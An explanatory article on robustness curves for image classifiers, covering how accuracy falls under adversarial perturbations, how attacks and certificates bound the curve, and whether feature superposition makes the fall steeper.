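# Robustness curves: how accuracy falls as inputs are perturbed, and how packing in more features affects the fall

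## What is a robustness curve, and what does it mean for features to be crowded?

A robustness curve is a graph of how a classifier's accuracy falls as the changes to its inputs grow larger. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, and a change too small for a person to notice can turn their correct answer into a wrong one. The curve measures this weakness. Since 2022 some researchers have suspected that how networks store information is part of the cause. On this view, a network represents more properties of its inputs than it has room for, and the properties interfere with each other. If that is right, a more crowded network should have a curve that falls earlier, faster, or both.

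### Perturbations and their size

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to force a machine learning system into an error. Usually the attacker starts from an ordinary input x and adds a perturbation, a small change to the numbers that make it up (for an image, the pixel values). The change has to be small so that the right answer stays the same. If an attacker paints a truck over a cat, the right answer may change too, so a classifier that switches from "cat" to "truck" hasn't necessarily made an error.

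The size of a perturbation is usually measured with a norm. For example, a perturbation might raise one pixel by 0.3, lower another by 0.4 and leave the rest unchanged. Its L0 norm, the number of entries changed, is 2. Its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, is 0.7. Its L2 norm, the straight-line length, is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and its L∞ norm, the largest absolute change, is 0.4. A limit of ε on the L∞ norm therefore allows every pixel to change at once, each by up to ε.

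*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) lists 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 as the standard L∞ limits for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A change of 1/255 is one step on the 8-bit scale that stores each colour. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the standard limits are 0.1 and 0.3. Researchers use norms because they are exact, but norms only approximate what a person would notice, since changes are easier to see in some parts of a picture than in others.

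For a given norm and size ε, robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every perturbation of size at most ε. This is a much harsher test than random trials, because a single perturbation that causes an error makes the input count as wrong, however rare such perturbations are. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. At ε = 0, robust accuracy is clean accuracy, the ordinary test score.

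### From one number to a curve

For an input x, let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong. If the classifier is already wrong about x, set d(x) = 0. This distance to error is how far x lies from the nearest point where the classifier gives a wrong label. An input survives every perturbation up to size ε exactly when its distance to error is greater than ε, so the robustness curve is

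ρ(ε) = P(d(x) > ε),

where P stands for the share of inputs. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define it in this form. Statisticians will recognise a survival function, the same object that gives the share of patients still alive after a given time, with perturbation size in place of time.

Under that formula, the curve starts at clean accuracy, because inputs with d(x) = 0 are excluded immediately, and it never rises after that.

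As the perturbation size grows from ε to ε + h, the curve falls by the fraction of inputs whose distance to the nearest error lies in that interval. If the distances have a probability density p, the slope is ρ′(ε) = −p(ε). The curve is therefore steep where many inputs are at nearly the same distance from an error, and flat where few are.

The area under the curve is the mean distance to error. With N inputs, each one adds 1/N to the curve's height until ε reaches its d(x), so it contributes a strip of height 1/N and length d(x). The areas of these strips add up to the average of d(x), with inputs misclassified before any perturbation counted as zeros.

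Five inputs are enough to see all of this at work. Suppose their distances to error are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5.

| ε | Inputs with d(x) > ε | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0 of 5 | 0% |

With only five inputs, the curve falls in steps. The largest drop, 40 percentage points, is at 0.2 because two inputs have that distance. The mean distance is (0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5)/5 = 0.2, which equals the area under the curve, 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.2.

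Carlini and colleagues describe two common definitions of robustness: the worst-case loss within a given perturbation budget, and the average size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. If the loss just counts errors, the curve's height at ε is one minus the worst-case loss within budget ε, and the area under the curve is the average size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

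A robustness curve means very little unless the norm is stated. A perturbation's L∞ norm is never larger than its L2 norm, which is never larger than its L1 norm. A budget of 0.1 in L∞ therefore permits every perturbation that a budget of 0.1 in L2 permits, and more, so the L∞ accuracy curve can never lie above the L2 curve for the same classifier.

Computing d(x) exactly is usually infeasible for a large network, so published curves are based on attacks, which are algorithms that search for a small perturbation that causes an error. If an attack misses the smallest such perturbation, the network looks more robust than it is.

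### Where the idea came from, and a trap in the literature

Researchers plotted the whole curve before it was called a robustness curve. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) recommended a "security evaluation curve", which shows how quickly performance drops as an attack gets stronger. They also meant it to cover other kinds of attack, such as adding more and more bad examples to the training data.

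Two groups then used the name "robustness curve" in 2019. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, gave a formal definition in order to study robustness without first choosing one ε and one norm. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, used accuracy against perturbation budget as a main measure in a benchmark of 15 attacks and 16 models. They also plotted accuracy against the number of steps or queries the attack uses, which measures how much work it takes to break a model.

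Dong and colleagues plotted accuracy, which falls as the perturbation grows. Göpfert and colleagues and Risse and colleagues plotted its complement, robust error, which starts at the ordinary error rate and rises. A higher curve is therefore better in the first paper and worse in the other two. Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which counts the inputs where a perturbation changes the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer was originally right. This curve always starts at zero and doesn't measure clean accuracy.

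Robustness is better shown as a curve because the comparison between two classifiers can depend on the perturbation size. Risse and colleagues give a toy example in which two classifiers separate the same data perfectly, one with a smooth boundary and the other with a squiggly one. At some size ε, the first gets half the inputs wrong and the second gets none wrong. At 2ε, the first still gets half wrong, but the second gets them all wrong. Either classifier can therefore be made to look far better by choosing the perturbation size. Yet of the 22 robustness papers Risse and colleagues checked from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results at only one size. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues still complain that current benchmarks evaluate models at one arbitrary ε.

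### Features, superposition and interference

Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a list of m numbers, its activations, which is a point in an m-dimensional activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) assume that a network represents features, which are properties of the input such as a curved edge or a floppy ear, and that each feature corresponds to a direction in that space. They admit that a satisfactory definition of "feature" is hard to find, and they work with several candidates. A fair amount of evidence supports the assumption about directions, including experiments in which researchers push the activations along such a direction and the network's output changes accordingly.

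If feature i is present with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, the layer's activations are approximately the sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … over all the features. To measure how strongly feature j is present, we take the dot product of the activations with vⱼ. When all the directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, this product is exactly aⱼ.

But a space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. A network that represents more than m features must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that some decoder can still approximately recover the features, so not every set of overlapping directions qualifies.

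Picture a flat sheet with five arrows that run from the centre to the corners of a regular pentagon. The sheet has two dimensions and the arrows stand for five features. Switch on one feature with strength 1 and read off the others. The two neighbouring arrows, 72 degrees away, each give a reading of about 0.31, and the two farther ones, 144 degrees away, each give about −0.81. None of those four features is present. These false readings are interference, and in general the reading for feature j is

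aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ),

the true strength plus whatever leaks in from features whose directions overlap with it.

Elhage and colleagues found this pentagon in a very small network trained to squeeze five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When every feature was present all the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When five equally important features were each present only 5% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Rare features seldom appear together, so their leaks seldom add up. The network's last step also sets negative values to zero, which removes the −0.81 readings, and a slight negative offset (a bias) reduces the 0.31 ones. So on ordinary inputs, the benefit of keeping more features outweighs the errors from superposition.

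The natural measure of crowding is features per dimension, the number of features a network represents divided by the number of dimensions that hold them. For the pentagon it is 5/2 = 2.5. In toy networks of this kind, we can compute it from the weights. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. A column's length is close to one if the network has learned the feature and close to zero if it has dropped it, so the sum of the squared entries of W roughly counts the learned features. Dividing this sum by m, the number of dimensions, gives features per dimension, and any value above 1 means superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) uses this measure. Elhage and colleagues plot its reciprocal, dimensions per feature, in which a smaller number means more crowding.

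Nobody has the full list of features in a trained image or language model, so nobody can do the sum exactly. A crude version uses only the outputs. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, or about two classes per dimension. The language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 vocabulary items from 4,096 dimensions, or over 31 per dimension. Since both models have more outputs than dimensions, some crowding seems to be normal.

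### The claim, and two meanings of "steeper"

An attacker can exploit interference by making many small changes to features that are irrelevant to the answer, which together leak into one that is relevant. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed, their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and that vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis propose that superposition may be a major contributor to adversarial examples, or even their primary cause. They also report that training a network to resist attacks reduces its superposition, which Elimadi (2026) tries to explain in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* Stevinson and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't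 necessary.

The claim is that a more crowded model has a steeper robustness curve. "Steeper" can be used loosely to mean that accuracy falls at a smaller ε, because inputs sit closer to an error. Strictly, it means that the model loses more accuracy per unit of perturbation size, which happens when many inputs are at similar distances from an error.

How abruptly accuracy falls and how early it falls can vary independently. If the five inputs at distances 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 were all at 0.2 instead, the mean distance would be the same, but accuracy would stay at 100% until ε reached 0.2 and then drop to zero in one step. The fall would be more abrupt but, on average, no earlier. If all five were at 0.1, the drop would be just as abrupt and would come sooner. Both properties can also change together. If each of the original distances were halved, the fall would be over by 0.25 instead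 of 0.5, at twice the average rate.

The toy-model results of Elhage and colleagues and of Gorton and Lewis can't show which meaning is right. Their networks reconstruct inputs rather than classify them, and both teams measured the damage at a single attack size, 10% of the average input's norm. One size would not be enough even for a classifier. At ε = 0.2, the model with every input at 0.2 and the model with every input at 0.1 both score 0%, against 20% for the original five, even though the first model scores 100% just below ε = 0.2 and the second already scores 0% at ε = 0.1.

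## How is the curve measured for a real network?

To plot a robustness curve, we need the distance to error, d(x), for every input. For a linear classifier with two classes, d(x) is the gap between the two scores divided by the length of the weight vector that produces the gap. Nobody has an equally simple formula for a deep network, so researchers work with bounds. Attacks give an upper bound on the curve, and certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation up to some size causes an error, give a lower bound.

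### Why the exact distance is out of reach

Many image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as every unit stays on the same side of zero, the whole network is linear and the distance to an error is easy to compute. But a perturbation can switch units on or off, and n units have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. To confirm a value of d(x), we have to rule out an error in every pattern that a smaller perturbation can reach. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that this verification is often intractable even for networks of modest size. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) still describes the problem as intractable in general for L∞ perturbations.

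If an attack finds an error at distance 0.3 from x, then d(x) is at most 0.3, though the attack may have missed a closer error. The distance the attack finds, d̂(x), is therefore never smaller than d(x), so the share of inputs with d̂(x) > ε is never smaller than the share with d(x) > ε. This means the measured curve lies on or above the true one at every ε.

The bound applies to the curve's height but not its slope, so a weak attack can make the fall look more or less abrupt than it is. The five inputs from before have true distances of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and the largest drop in their curve is 40 points. If a weak attack returns 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, the largest drop is 60 points. If another returns 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the largest drop is 20 points.

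The measurement error can be large. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) compares a new attack with an older one, C&W, on the same network, which was trained to resist attacks on MNIST digits. The median L2 distance to error was 3.24 with C&W and 1.15 with the new attack.

### Attacks at a fixed size

The most popular test is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker knows the network's weights, fixes a limit ε and runs a loop for each image:

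1. Start at the image, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Also compute the loss's gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss.
3. Under an L∞ limit, move every pixel one fixed step in that direction.
4. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit. If it has left the valid brightness range, pull it back into the range. This is the projection.
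5. Return to step 2, typically 100 times or more.

If the network mislabels any point along the way, the image counts as wrong at size ε.

One run over the test set gives one point on the curve, so the attacker repeats it over a grid of sizes, such as 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. A perturbation that works at 2/255 is also within the limit at 4/255, so an image misclassified at one size also counts as misclassified at every larger one. Dong and colleagues therefore use a binary search for each image, trying a middle size, then going lower if the attack succeeds and higher if it fails. With 32 candidate sizes, this takes five runs per image instead of 32.

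PGD often misses errors that exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. They also propose a loss based on the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Unlike cross-entropy, this ratio doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant.

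The choice of loss in the attack can determine the measured robust accuracy. For one CIFAR-10 network with 93.52% clean accuracy, Auto-PGD gave a robust accuracy at 8/255 of 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.00% with a new loss aimed at particular wrong classes.

Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one for each loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as wrong if any of the four succeeds. For all but one of 49 published networks, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight.

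### Attacks that return a distance

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, with no limit fixed in advance. Scionis and colleagues turned Auto-PGD into such an attack by adjusting the limit as it runs. The limit shrinks towards the smallest distance found so far after a success and expands after a failure. The attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it found.

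One run of a minimum-distance attack gives a distance for every image. Counting the correctly classified images whose distance exceeds each ε then gives the whole curve, without a preset grid of ε values. AutoAttack, by contrast, reports only whether each image is still classified correctly at the chosen ε, even though one of its components searches for minimum distances.

In practice the software matters too. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found five programming errors. Different implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results. Many also return the last point they reached, which isn't necessarily the best one, so AttackBench watches every query and keeps the smallest successful perturbation. (A query is one pass through the network, either forwards to compute the scores or backwards to compute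 the gradient.)

### Why several attacks are better than one

Since every attack gives an upper bound on d(x), the smallest distance that any of them finds for a given input is also an upper bound, and the tightest one available. Here are two imperfect attacks on the five inputs:

| Input | True distance | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
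| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At ε = 0.2, robust accuracy is 40% under attack A alone and 60% under attack B alone. Taking the minimum over the two attacks for each input gives 20%, which is the true value. The lower of the two curves would overstate it at 40%, because the attacks fail on different inputs. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend combining attacks input by input, though they add that the strongest single attack often gives nearly the same result.

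A single attack can overestimate a network's robust accuracy. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.031 and measured robust accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44% under the four attacks in AutoAttack separately, and 18.50% under all four together. The network's designers had reported 52.4%.

### Spending a budget of queries

Running every attack on every image takes a lot of computation, and many of the attacks find the same errors. Scionis and colleagues ask which combination of attacks comes closest to the full set for a given number of queries. They therefore need a score for how close an attack's curve is to the best available one.

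They use a score from AttackBench, which they call the Attack Optimality Index (AOI). First take the smallest distance that any attack in the pool finds for each input. The resulting curve is the attack frontier, and ε_min is the size at which it reaches zero. Let A(a) be the area under attack a's curve from 0 to ε_min, and A* the area under the frontier over the same range. With ρ(0) for clean accuracy,

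AOI(a) = [ρ(0) · ε_min − A(a)] / [ρ(0) · ε_min − A*].

ρ(0) · ε_min is the area we'd get if the attack left accuracy at its clean value. The index is therefore the area the attack removes divided by the area the whole pool removes. An attack that matches the frontier scores 1, and one that never succeeds within ε_min scores 0.

In the five-input example, the frontier reaches zero at 0.6 and clean accuracy is 0.8, so the rectangle has area 0.48. The area under the frontier is 0.22, which leaves 0.26 above it. Attack A's curve has area 0.24 up to 0.6, so its AOI is (0.48 − 0.24)/0.26 ≈ 0.92. Attack B's has area 0.29, so its AOI is (0.48 − 0.29)/0.26 ≈ 0.73. The whole pool scores 1 by definition, even though it overestimates the fifth distance. A high AOI therefore means that an attack is nearly as good as the rest of the pool, but the whole pool can still overestimate the true distances.

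Scionis and colleagues built their pool from seven minimum-norm attacks, though not every attack works in every norm. They added runs from random starting points and runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries per image. They used 30 networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), with 1,000 images for each. They chose the combinations on 17 of the networks and kept the other 13 for testing.

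Their greedy method starts with no attacks and tries every way of giving one run more queries, in multiples of 100. It picks the option with the largest gain in average AOI per added query, then repeats until the budget runs out or no option improves the average. For L∞ and a budget of 4,000 queries, it gave 800 queries to an attack called FMN, 800 to their minimum-norm Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and 2,400 to the same Auto-PGD attack with Croce and Hein's loss. The combinations for 8,000 and 12,000 queries extend the smaller ones, so a larger budget can lower the measured curve but never raise it.

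On the 13 held-out networks, the combinations compared with AutoAttack as follows:

| Norm | Average AOI, 4,000 queries | Average AOI, 12,000 queries | AOI at least equal to AutoAttack's (12,000) | Robust accuracy at the reference size at least as low (12,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.83% | 98.94% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 98.83% | 99.56% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 99.29% | 99.57% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

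The last column compares the methods at the single perturbation size where benchmarks normally run AutoAttack. For L2, the new combinations are clearly stronger, with robust accuracy 1.5 points lower on average. For one ImageNet network at ε = 3, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the 12,000-query combination.

For L∞ at the reference size, AutoAttack is the better test on most of the networks, though only by 0.2 points on average. Its largest advantage was on an ImageNet network at 4/255, where it lowered accuracy to 32.2% with 3,244 queries per image, while the new combination lowered it to 33.1% with 12,000. Most attacks were developed for L∞ and for tests at a single perturbation size, whereas the greedy method was designed for the whole curve.

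The AOI comparison needs some caution. AutoAttack doesn't return distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten sizes per network and joined the results with straight lines. Wherever the real curve sags between two of those sizes, the line lies above it and AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. That could account for some of the smaller gaps in AOI, but not for the L2 results at the reference size, which involve no interpolation. The 12,000-query combination is still a sensible default for someone who wants a whole curve, with AutoAttack as a check at one or two sizes. (The team also uses its curves to rank defences, with a Defense Optimality Index.)

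### Certified curves

An attack gives only an upper bound on the true curve, however strong the attack is. A certificate is a proof that the classifier's answer can't change within some radius r(x) of the input x. If that answer is correct, d(x) is at least r(x). The certified accuracy at ε, which is the share of inputs that are classified correctly and have r(x) > ε, is therefore a lower bound on the true curve.

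When both bounds are tight, they determine robust accuracy almost exactly. The most resistant MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3, and AutoAttack showed that it was at most 93.96%. But its designers had trained it to be easy to certify. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of robust networks, warns that certified bounds often underestimate robustness significantly, especially for networks trained without certification.

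One way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the network's scores can change. Suppose no score can change by more than L, called a Lipschitz constant, per unit of perturbation size. If the correct class leads by m, the lead can't disappear before the perturbation reaches m/(2L), because the top score falls by at most L per unit and the runner-up rises by at most L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such work, notes that once L is known, a certificate takes only one forward pass.

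Finding a useful L is harder. We can multiply the constants of the layers, but the product is usually far too large. If each of ten layers can at most double a change, the product is 1,024, even though there may be no change that all ten layers double. An L this large makes the certified radius tiny. Designers avoid this by building networks whose layers can't magnify changes.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, did this with matrices that rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, and the whole network has L = 1. They scaled the network to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, and at ε = 1 it improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type. This is progress for a method that had struggled with ImageNet, but it applies to networks built for the purpose and doesn't give us a useful lower curve for an ordinary classifier.

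Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier, at the cost of replacing it with a different one. Take a base classifier, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of the input, and repeat many times. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer. Let pA be the probability of that answer and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer then can't change within an L2 radius of

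R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal distribution, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. On this scale, moving the input by a distance r can change either value by at most r/σ. The leader loses at most r/σ and the runner-up gains at most r/σ, so they can't meet until 2r/σ equals the gap between them. Solving for r gives the formula. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

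The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. The base classifier, run once without noise, may have an error much closer to the input, so a certified curve for the smoothed classifier and an attack curve for the base classifier aren't lower and upper bounds on the same curve.

A smoothed curve can also drop sharply because of the sample size rather than the classifier. We have to estimate pA from samples, and a finite number of samples can't show that it equals 1. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence that pA is at least 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to about 3.81σ. The certified curve reaches zero by that radius however robust the classifier is, so anyone studying steepness should ignore a drop there.

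### How a curve exposes a failed attack

A measured curve can show that the attack used to produce it is broken, because some curves are impossible. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that accuracy falls to zero when the attack has no limit on size, since an attacker can always replace the image with one from another class. If the curve levels off at 30%, the attack is broken. Accuracy must also fall to the level of guessing by an L∞ change of 0.5 when pixel values are between 0 and 1, because a change of that size can turn any image into the same plain grey. For MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9, so a reported median distance to error above 9 must be wrong.

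Accuracy also can't rise with ε, so if PGD gives 45% at 4/255 and 48% at 8/255, it must have missed some errors at 8/255. This check only works on raw results from separate runs at each size. Even if the attack missed errors, the curve can never rise if it is made by counting minimum-norm distances or if the evaluator carries failures forward to larger sizes.

A common reason for a failed attack is gradient masking, where errors are close by but the gradient doesn't point towards them. This can happen when a network includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, or adds random noise. It can also happen by accident when a network is very confident. If the correct class scores 110 higher than every other class, the others get probabilities of about e⁻¹¹⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁸. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient is also zero and PGD has no direction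 to move in.

Croce and Hein found almost exactly this in a CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy. At ε = 0.031, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only to 79.67%, and almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the network's scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of the network's answers, and PGD's estimate of robust accuracy fell sharply. With the full AutoAttack, the estimate was 40.22%.

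The best warning sign of masking is a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based one. The gradient-based attack has more information, so it should do at least as well. In the network where AutoAttack's four components disagreed so widely, the gradient-free Square Attack gave the lowest result, 20.44%, compared with 32.34% for the best gradient-based attack. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying perturbations made for a similar network, sampling random perturbations, and doubling the number of steps to see whether the result changes. Scionis and colleagues combine only gradient-based attacks, and they acknowledge that these combinations can't faithfully evaluate networks that mask their gradients. AutoAttack has an advantage on such networks because it includes Square Attack.

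An attack can pass all of these checks and still be weak. For example, an attack that reliably returns twice the true distance would give a smooth curve that falls to zero without ever rising.

### Sampling error

Researchers also estimate the curve from a limited number of test inputs. If the robust accuracy at some ε is p and the test has N randomly chosen inputs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = 0.5 and N = 1,000, that is 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±3 points. With 10,000 inputs, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, the interval is about ±1 point.

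Those ranges apply to one point on the curve. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result for empirical distributions, gives a 95% band for the whole curve at once of ±√(ln 40 / 2N), or about ±4.3 percentage points for 1,000 inputs. Sampling error can push the measured curve up or down, while a weak attack can only push it up.

The sampling error of ±3 points matters less when two attacks are compared on the same network and images. AutoAttack's lead of 0.9 points on the ImageNet network means it fooled a net nine more of the 1,000 images. That difference is exact for the tested images, and the sampling error only reflects how well they represent all other images.

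Sampling error affects the curve's measured steepness more than its height. If 5% of 1,000 inputs have distances to error between two perturbation sizes, accuracy drops by 5 percentage points between those sizes, with a 95% range of about ±1.4 points. The slope is therefore uncertain by more than a quarter of its value. The relative uncertainty is greater for narrower intervals because they contain fewer inputs. A test can therefore be large enough to show that two networks differ in accuracy at every size, but too small to show which one's accuracy falls more steeply.

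## What decides where the curve falls and how abruptly?

We can calculate a linear classifier's exact robustness curve without running an attack. With two classes, the classifier picks a class by the sign of w·x + b, where x is the input, w holds a weight for each entry of x, and b is a constant. Its curve depends on the norm, the weights and the data.

### Straight and curved boundaries

To bring the total to zero, an attacker has to change it by |w·x + b|. How much a perturbation of size ε can change it depends on the norm. Under L∞, the best attack moves every entry by ε in the harmful direction, which changes the total by ε‖w‖1, where ‖w‖1 is the sum of the absolute weights. Under L2, the best attack moves the input parallel to w, for a change of ε‖w‖2. Under L1, it spends the whole budget on the entry with the largest weight, for a change of ε‖w‖∞. In general, Hölder's inequality limits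 the change under an Lp norm to ε‖w‖q, where q is the dual exponent, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. Some perturbation always reaches that limit, so the distance to error of a correctly classified input is

d(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖q.

If the weights are 3 and −4 and the total is 6, the distance is 6/7 ≈ 0.86 in L∞, 6/5 = 1.2 in L2 and 6/4 = 1.5 in L1.

The classifier applies the same weights to every input, so each input's L2 distance is 1.4 times its L∞ distance. The L2 curve is therefore the L∞ curve stretched by 1.4 along the ε axis, which divides its slope by 1.4. Göpfert and colleagues proved that the curves are related by a stretch for L1, L2 and L∞, and Risse and colleagues extended the result to every Lp norm. The stretch factor is the ratio of the two dual norms of w.

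The rule fails when the boundary is curved, because the shortest route to an error then points in different directions from different inputs. Göpfert and colleagues use a classifier whose boundary is the parabola x₂ = x₁² and a set of points that all lie at L2 distance 1 from it. The L2 curve falls in a single step, while the L1 and L∞ curves fall in several. From (0, −1), which is outside the parabola, the shortest route is straight up, and the distance is 1 in all three norms. From about (1.21, −0.46), also outside, the shortest route is diagonal, and the distance is still 1 in L2 but about 0.71 in L∞ and 1.41 in L1.

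Deep networks have a local version of the linear formula. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that a small attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the loss's gradient at x. The gradient takes the place of w, but it differs from one input to the next, so a network's accuracy may fall abruptly under one norm and gradually under another.

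### Many weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which the curve can fall at an arbitrarily small perturbation while clean accuracy stays near 100%. The correct label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A "feature" here is an entry of the input, not a direction inside a network. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as y only 51% of the time.

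Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise, because the average has mean ηy and a standard deviation of only 1/√d. An L∞ attacker moves every weak feature by ε towards the wrong sign, which moves the average by exactly ε. A classifier that uses the sign of the average therefore has the curve

ρ(ε) = Φ(√d(η − ε)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If η = 3/√d, clean accuracy is Φ(3) ≈ 99.9% for any d. The curve reaches 50% at ε = η, which is 0.3 for d = 100 and 0.03 for d = 10,000.

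Göpfert and colleagues plotted curves for this classifier and a second one that uses only the strong feature. The second curve starts lower, at 95%, but stays flat until ε reaches 1, when the attacker can cancel the strong feature.

| ε (L∞) | Average of 100 weak features | Average of 10,000 weak features | Strong feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 97.7% | 95% |
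| 0.03 | 99.7% | 50% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 99.2% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 0.1% | 0% | 95% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The strong-feature classifier's curve falls the most abruptly of the three, dropping vertically, but it's still the one to choose against an L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.5.

In the formula, η sets where accuracy falls and d sets how steeply. At the midpoint, accuracy drops by about 4 percentage points per 0.01 of ε for d = 100, and by about 40 for d = 10,000. If η stays at 0.3 while d grows from 100 to 10,000, the midpoint stays at 0.3, but accuracy then drops from 97.7% at ε = 0.28 to 2.3% at ε = 0.32. Adding equally weak features therefore makes the fall more abrupt but no earlier. In the table, the fall also comes earlier because each of the 10,000 features is ten times weaker.

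None of this involves crowding. Each input feature has its own dimension, at right angles to the others, so the features don't interfere. A curve that falls early and steeply is therefore not, by itself, evidence of superposition.

The comparison with the strong feature also depends on the norm. The averaging classifier gives each weak feature a weight of 1/d, so ‖w‖1 = 1 and ‖w‖2 = 1/√d, and its L2 distances are √d times its L∞ distances. With η = 3/√d, its L2 curve is Φ(3 − ε) for every d. The strong-feature classifier has only one non-zero weight, so its curve is the same in every norm. Under L2, the averaging classifier is more accurate at every ε, with 97.7% against 95% just below ε = 1 and 50% against zero at ε = 3. The weak features are fragile under L∞ because that norm lets the attacker move every one of them by the full ε.

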